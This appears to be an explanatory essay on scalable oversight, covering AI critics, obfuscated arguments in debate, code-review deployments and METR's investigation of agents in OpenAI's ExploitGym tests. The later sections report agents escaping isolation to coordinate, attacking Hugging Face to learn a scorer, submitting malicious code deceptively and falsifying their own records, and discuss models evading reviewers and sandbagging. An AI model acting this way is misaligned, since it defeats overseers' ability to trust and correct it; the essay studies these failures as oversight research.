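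Training makes the shared errors more important because it removes the others. Suppose 100 answers contain ten flaws, eight of which the critic can detect. If training on critic-assisted ratings eliminated seven of those eight, one flaw that the critic detects and two that it misses would remain. The share of flaws the critic finds would fall from 80% to one in three, although the critic had not changed. Developers who counted its comments would see reported flaws fall from eight to one and might conclude that the model had become almost flawless.

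A different kind of reviewer, perhaps an unaided labeler, could reveal the problem if its judgment did not depend on the critic. Labels made with AI assistance can come to share the AI's errors, as Shi and colleagues found with other kinds of AI help.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic can also fail when it suspects that an answer is wrong and has no reason to hide its suspicion. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, found this problem in experiments with human debaters. As Irving described the experiments to 80,000 Hours, the debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen its context. Barnes looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and ran more debates. This worked several times, but one kind of dishonest argument remained that nobody could rule out.

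Researchers call it an obfuscated argument. It works as follows:

1. A debater defends a false answer with a long, complicated argument in which every part looks plausible.
2. At least one part must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.
3. The honest debater says that there is probably a mistake somewhere.
4. The other replies that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.
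5. The judge sees a plausible argument with no specific objection to it, and accepts the false answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credits Barnes with an example about prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime and splits the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that no number in a certain range divides it. If the number is the product of two large primes, the smaller one lies in one of the ranges, so one part is false. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it, so the opponent may know that the claim is false but be unable to say which part is wrong. The judge could run the fast test herself in this example, but most questions have no such test.

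Irving and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2018 prime-counting debate by assuming an opponent with unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has.

Rejecting any argument that the opponent doubts would not solve the problem. A dishonest opponent can say "there is probably a mistake somewhere" about a correct argument too, and nobody could prove the opponent wrong without checking every part. The judge would then reject long, correct arguments, but if she ignored vague doubts, she would accept false ones.

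A single critique, like a debate, can fail when the critic cannot locate the flaw. Each of CriticGPT's comments has to quote a passage and explain what is wrong with it. Suppose an AI submits a long argument that a large program never opens a file outside "/safedir". A critic may predict with fair confidence that the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar programs usually do open such files, but be unable to find the step that fails, so it has no passage to quote. This may partly explain why models detect some flaws they do not describe.

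The labeler could probably confirm the flaw in a minute if someone showed her the right step. Asking only whether people can verify a reported flaw therefore misses this case, because nobody can report it. Leike's rule that people should reject work without evidence doesn't help either, because there is plenty of evidence, almost all of it sound.

Irving thinks the problem will likely, though not certainly, affect any form of scalable oversight that developers push past the point where people can supervise reliably, including amplification and methods in which an AI judges answers by written principles. The lack of recent examples is weak evidence against this because, as Irving writes in a forum comment, later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect the problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also says that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of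 debate, whereas people can debate for hours.

### Training the critic together with the model

An obvious reply to the Go example is to keep training the critic too, so that it can learn to find the flaws the model has recently started to produce. Kenton and colleagues have the best evidence for this. In their math experiment, accuracy stayed near its peak when the critic kept learning, while a fixed critic gave no benefit.

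Irving illustrates the idea with Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state bills containing clauses that gave him more power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after they had passed the bills. Irving argues that the trick would have failed if an equally skilled rival had read each draft and pointed out the clause.

This deals well with flaws that a capable critic can find and people can confirm, but the critic still has an incentive to exaggerate. In the math experiment, the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, just as a rival of Moses would have had reasons to attack even his honest bills. The judge still has to tell real objections from invented ones, and to keep up as both systems learn to persuade her.

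Developers can update the judge too, by collecting new human ratings as the model changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated updates slow over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain. Each round also adds to the cost. Irving thinks the training methods that turn out to be safe may be slower and more expensive than the alternatives, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies racing one another may not be willing to use them.

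Using a different model as the critic would address shared blind spots, since models with different training are less likely to miss the same things. But it makes hidden flaws harder to expose. In his forum comments, Irving writes that a debater should not be able to hide much from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. If the debater is very different from its opponent, or stronger, it may find arguments that the opponent cannot answer. A developer therefore wants a critic that is different enough to catch what the model misses but similar enough to share its knowledge. Using one critic of each kind might help, though a labeler would have to decide between them when they disagreed.

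### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, gives the most developed reply to obfuscated arguments. It changes the honest opponent's task. In the older form of debate, one system splits a problem into parts and answers each, and the opponent has to name a part with a wrong answer. In the new form, the first system, the prover, still splits the problem, but the second, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true.

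The estimator can therefore indicate that an argument may be wrong without locating the mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 parts, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true, which is accurate given the available information and enough to lower the judge's confidence. If the conclusion needs all 100 parts and the judge treated these probabilities as independent, she would give it only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), instead of accepting it because nobody had found the mistake.

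The prover can then challenge an estimate and argue about that part in the next round. This helps the prover only if it has information about the part that the estimator lacks. If the prover can't identify the false part either, it has no better estimate to offer. If it hides a mistake again in the next round, the error in the estimator's probability is at most 1/q², according to the paper's overview, where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, that is 0.01 percentage points.

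This protection depends on several assumptions. Both systems must have access to the same heuristics, the rules of thumb and intuitions they use to judge whether something is true. Irving says that in practice they should be the same model or similar ones. The prover must also know how to answer the claims correctly. The AI in Leike's example, which designs a good drug using an intuition it cannot support, may not meet this condition.

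Another assumption, stability, is that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. An argument based on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable because it still holds if one piece is weaker than it seemed. A security argument in which every step has to hold is much less stable. If each of 100 estimates may be off by one percentage point, the combined errors can change the conclusion. There is also a technical condition called compactness.

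Even under these assumptions, the method helps only if people judge the individual parts correctly. Irving worries about biases that most people share, which would remain in any procedure built from human judgments. His example is that people like to believe a new safety method will work, which could bias how they judge safety research done by AI systems. Many organizations plan to use AI for this research, and Leike's plan depends on people judging it.

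The method therefore needs more work before a developer could give it to labelers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe, and lists research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was compelling. In his 2026 interview, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

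### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. The forum user gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that the two began by stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky proposed that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

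However, Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligent AI. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he said. He thinks the AI companies' mixture of training for good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring could succeed, but calls it "very dicey".

He argues for continuing because researchers have tried few of the possible methods and done little theoretical work, so useful results may be within reach. Resolution plans to look for them by proving results about simplified models of superintelligent AI and by designing small experiments that reproduce specific obstacles, such as obfuscated arguments. He expects an eventual solution to combine scalable oversight with a better understanding of how training shapes a model's character.

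People who reject debate altogether object that a system that plans how to win may consider ways of winning that have nothing to do with the argument. Better rules for arguing would not address this. The same concern would apply to critics trained to win a judge's approval if they were capable enough, which is one reason companies also monitor what their models do.

Irving hopes imperfect oversight might be enough if models that help supervise their successors tend to correct small errors, as the induction behind recursive reward modeling requires. But if developers have to hit a precise target, he says, "we're not going to make it".

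## How developers use critics now, and whether a human still judges

Developers already use AI critics every day, although nobody has solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. The best-documented use is code review, in which a critic comments on a proposed change to a company's software before the company adopts it. The comments go to an engineer who wants working code, and no labeler takes part. In some other uses, no person reads what the critic writes.

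### Whether OpenAI put CriticGPT to work

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into its labeling, and that it planned to put the research into practice. Claims that OpenAI deployed CriticGPT to its labelers rely on this announcement, but it describes only intentions, and OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed since then that it went ahead. It may have done so without announcing it, since companies publish little about how they collect labels.

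The closest thing to a follow-up, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different use, the automated code reviewer that OpenAI built into its Codex coding system. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The team credits CriticGPT with shaping its methods but adds that it was for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". In context, that judgment is about reviewing real software, so it doesn't settle whether CriticGPT ever helped labelers, who rated much shorter pieces of code.

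### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which is fast but hides how a change affects the rest of the program. OpenAI's reviewer can read the project's entire code and run it. When the team gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer like this could test the safe-directory function by creating "/safedir_backup" and trying to open a file in it, which would spare the engineer from having to confirm the flaw.

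OpenAI then trained its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, specifically to review code. The training favored comments that are correct and important over comments that cover every possible problem. Trębacz and colleagues do not describe the reward they used, but they explain the reason for this preference. Engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time, so a comment should appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

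P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through needless changes and lost trust. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct saves an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. For one that is 30% likely to be correct, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. With these numbers, the reviewer should post a comment only when it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct.

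Engineers can adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and serious problems to reporting everything. But the standard setting misses some bugs by design, and the induction behind recursive reward modeling requires a critic that finds every serious flaw. If the reviewer leaves no comments, the engineer learns only that no problem met its confidence threshold. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer for verification.

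### What engineers' responses measure

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request in OpenAI's own repositories. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

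These numbers come from people doing real work, unlike the results of OpenAI's two critic experiments. But they measure whether engineers accepted a comment, and an accepted comment may not have fixed anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are different events. If an engineer followed CriticGPT's advice and replaced "startswith" with "commonpath" in the safe-directory function, the comment would count as a success, but the function would still follow symlinks out of the directory. The same paper cites a deployment at Beko in which people resolved 73.8% of automated comments. Someone can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so this figure doesn't show that Beko's reviewer is better than OpenAI's.

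Engineers also ignore comments that are right. Trębacz says that several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and realized it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code.

Their difficulty is a problem for critic-assisted labeling, because labelers always judge code that they do not maintain. The induction requires people to rate the first critiques without help. They may be able to do this for a ten-line function, but not for an ordinary change to a large program. If so, the first critics would have to learn from much simpler work than developers want them to review.

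A better measure would be how many bugs remain after review. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's merged pull requests have needed later bug fixes, but they give no numbers and no comparison with similar code that the reviewer had not read.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a group of AI agents searches each pull request for bugs, checks its findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15–25. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents cannot approve a change, and approval remains "a human call".

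In one case, an engineer made a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer fixed it after the agents flagged it, and later said they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic describes the failure as easy to read past but obvious once pointed out, which makes it a good example of a confirmable flaw.

Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. Some wrong findings may go unmarked, since an engineer in a hurry can ignore them. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how many bugs the system misses, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a partial answer. The company went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review would have caught about a third of them.

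A third is impressive because the people who wrote and released the code had missed all of these bugs. This is some of the best evidence that critics find serious flaws that capable professionals miss in practice. But the analysis was retrospective, so it does not show that a busy engineer would have believed each warning. It also does not show that the engineers could not have found the bugs with more time.

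The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with a claim by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. In a Fortune video from the same month, *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), he said that by having several agents review code from different perspectives, "we catch pretty much every bug". He may have had a newer or more thorough system in mind, but the one-third figure comes from an actual count.

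Google does not appear to have published comparable numbers for an AI reviewer. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates three quarters of the company's new code and that human developers then review it. According to an older Google figure, code authors handled 7.5% of reviewers' comments by applying an edit suggested by a model, but that model was responding to reviews rather than writing them.

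### Who judges in each arrangement

A developer can send a critic's output to three different places, and the choice determines who judges the answer.

| Where the critic's output goes | Who judges the answer | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| To a labeler | The labeler, whose rating trains the model | OpenAI's experiments, and its 2024 plan for CriticGPT |
| To the person using the answer | That person, who accepts, changes or rejects it | Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic |
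| Into the training reward | The critic | OpenAI's coding models, DeepSeek's proof writer |

In the first arrangement, a labeler reads the critic's comment about "startswith" in the safe-directory function and lowers her rating. In the second, a programmer reads the comment and fixes the function before using it, and the mistake may never be used to train the model that wrote the function. In the third, the model receives a lower reward during training and nobody reads the comment.

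Critic-assisted labeling fits the original aim of amplification because the labeler's assisted judgments train the next model. Code review also helps a person judge, but it fits that aim only if the company trains on engineers' decisions. Trębacz says deployment gives OpenAI the opportunity to do this, providing "extra training signals for recursive reward modeling". An engineer who acts on one comment and dismisses another has in effect rated two critiques, and she has a stronger reason than a contractor to judge them correctly because she will have to keep working with the code.

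Such a signal would have gaps. If the reviewer overlooks a bug, the engineer has no comment to accept or reject, so the reviewer learns nothing unless someone traces a later failure back to that change. Engineers may also accept a harmless but pointless suggestion because complying is quicker than arguing.

It is less clear whether using a critic's verdict as the reward departs from amplification, since a reward model already stands in for labelers in ordinary RLHF. A critic can stand in for them too if people keep rating samples of the work, with help from assistants they have already checked, and the critic keeps learning from those ratings. If a developer instead asks a model to grade answers by written instructions, people have judged only the instructions. This may train a capable model, but it doesn't make human overseers any better at judging that model's work.

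Some companies have also removed the human from part of code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines a risk score, an AI reviewer and fixed checks. It automatically approves and merges some changes of low to medium complexity and sends riskier ones to people. Engineers reverted the changes it approved a third as often as other changes, but the comparison favors RADAR because the system selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Nobody reads the approved changes before they take effect, so people exercise judgment by deciding which kinds of change are safe enough to merge without human review.

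### Training a model against a critic's verdict

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes AI companies have trained their models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model. A model completes a task, and a model then judges the result. Irving was not working at an AI company in this period and says he doesn't know for certain. He thinks this method lets companies train on tasks with no clear test of success, but that "eventually it breaks down".

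OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Trębacz and colleagues write that the company relies on automated checks, which they call reward models, when it trains models to write code. Unlike the reviewer that engineers see, these checks are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms, because no engineer has to investigate each one. In the earlier example, removing the 10 minutes of checking lowers the confidence needed for a comment to be worthwhile from 37.5% to 25%. The checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code would have to guess, such as exactly what the instructions required.

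The post confirms that AI verdicts serve as rewards, but it does not say whether the model that writes the code also performs these checks. DeepSeek's proof-writing model comes closer to self-critique, because part of its reward depended on assessing its own proofs accurately.

Trębacz and colleagues expect the kind of failure Irving describes. A model trained too hard against one of these checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that passes the check but frustrates users. Partly for this reason, they treat the reviewer for engineers as a separate training task. This should help, because a model has less opportunity to learn the weaknesses of a reviewer that does not set its reward. But Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may miss the same errors as the writer.

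The team looks for signs that Codex has learned to avoid detection by its reviewer, although it concedes that no clean measurement exists. It compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in code by Codex and in code by people, and judges the reviewer similarly effective on both. Authors acted on fairly similar shares of the comments, 46% for Codex's code and 53% for people's. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made. If Codex had learned to write bugs that the reviewer never notices, those bugs would produce no comments, and both rates could stay the same.

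Another OpenAI test is less reassuring. The team took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the newer reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. It caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the idea that checking is easier than producing. But it consistently caught more of the bugs in human code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the team reduced the computation. Codex's bugs may be subtler, or the reviewer may tend to overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

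### Too much work and work that is too hard

Companies mostly say they use AI reviewers because they have so much code to check. Anthropic says that people had been skimming many pull requests instead of reading them closely. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview study, developers complained of more and larger pull requests, pressure to work faster, and authors who took too little responsibility for AI-written code. The developers used AI to write review comments, understand changes, and decide which changes most needed their attention.

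A company can have more code changes than its people have time to review, even if they could judge any one of them. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. If the time available for review had stayed the same, code that once got 40 minutes of attention would now get five. Adding reviewers would solve this problem, at least in principle, but it would not help with a change that no reviewer could judge even in a week.

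The code review figures are therefore mainly evidence about volume. They show scalable oversight in Shlegeris's quantitative sense but not in the strict sense, because a patient engineer could have confirmed the bugs the reviewers reported.

When there is too much work to review, the reviewing can also become too hard. Trębacz worries that a company could produce so much code that its engineers stop understanding how their own systems work. Each change might still be simple, but nobody would know enough about the rest of the program to say whether the change was safe. Extra reviewers hired at that point would have no colleague who could explain the system to them.

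### How METR checked the AI that read for it

People investigating what AI agents have done face the same problem of volume. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 took part, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

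METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them.

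The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 for the whole investigation. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. The investigators tested the results in several ways:

- They read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves. The AI had usually chosen these passages, but some were random.
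- They had other agents review the first agents' conclusions.
- They drew 100 messages at random and had an agent search the transcripts for the author of each, to find out whether any transcripts were missing. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a definite or likely author for six more.
- They asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, to test an AI-assisted reconstruction of when things happened. The reconstructed times were within a few minutes at most.

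The last two checks are the most convincing because they compare the AI's work with something it did not produce. An earlier version of the message search shows why that matters. Using a smaller set of transcripts, METR had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six.

Using one AI to check another's reading of a transcript worked less well. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too worrying. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and a second reader built on the same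 model did the same.

Other errors went unnoticed for some time. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the agents' attempts to falsify their own records by making a command appear to return output it had not produced. A later search found at least 96 successful attempts.

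METR could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. When the AI pointed out an incident, they could confirm it by reading the passage, but they could not confirm a report that nothing worse had happened. Similarly, a labeler cannot confirm a critic's report that an answer has no further flaws.

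This was mainly a problem of volume. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The human investigators formed the conclusions, but METR says they had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

Hall and Thompson tested AI readers on transcripts that people had already labeled. When set to falsely flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best readers caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities.

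At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the AI would flag 80 of them along with 495 that did not. About one flagged transcript in seven would be a real case, and 20 cases would go unread. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every instance. Researchers had also produced most of the sandbagging by telling models to do it, and a model that hid its abilities without being told to might be harder to catch.

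One response is to ask for claims that a person can test. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes an assistant that answers questions about an AI model with a program that anyone can run. To look for sandbagging, the program would give the model the same tasks with and without a notice that it is taking a safety test, then compare the quality of its answers. The person would no longer have to trust the assistant's summary. But in Steinhardt's example another language model scores the answers, so the person would still rely on an AI's judgment of their quality.

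### Where a proof checker decides

Some work needs neither a critic nor a human to judge whether it is correct. A formal proof checker is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, regardless of the proof's length or author. Irving called proofs "a purely verifiable reward" in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and his organization plans to use them to speed up its theoretical work on alignment. An AI trained against such a checker gets no reward for sounding persuasive, and the checker rejects an obfuscated argument at the first step that does not follow.

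People still have to decide what to prove. Someone could ask an AI for a proof that the safe-directory function never opens a file outside "/safedir". The statement to be proved would have to define "outside" formally. If its author defined it by the path and forgot about symlinks, a valid proof could certify a function that still opens "/etc/passwd" through a link. A critic could point out that the definition ignores symlinks, and a person could confirm that objection in a minute.
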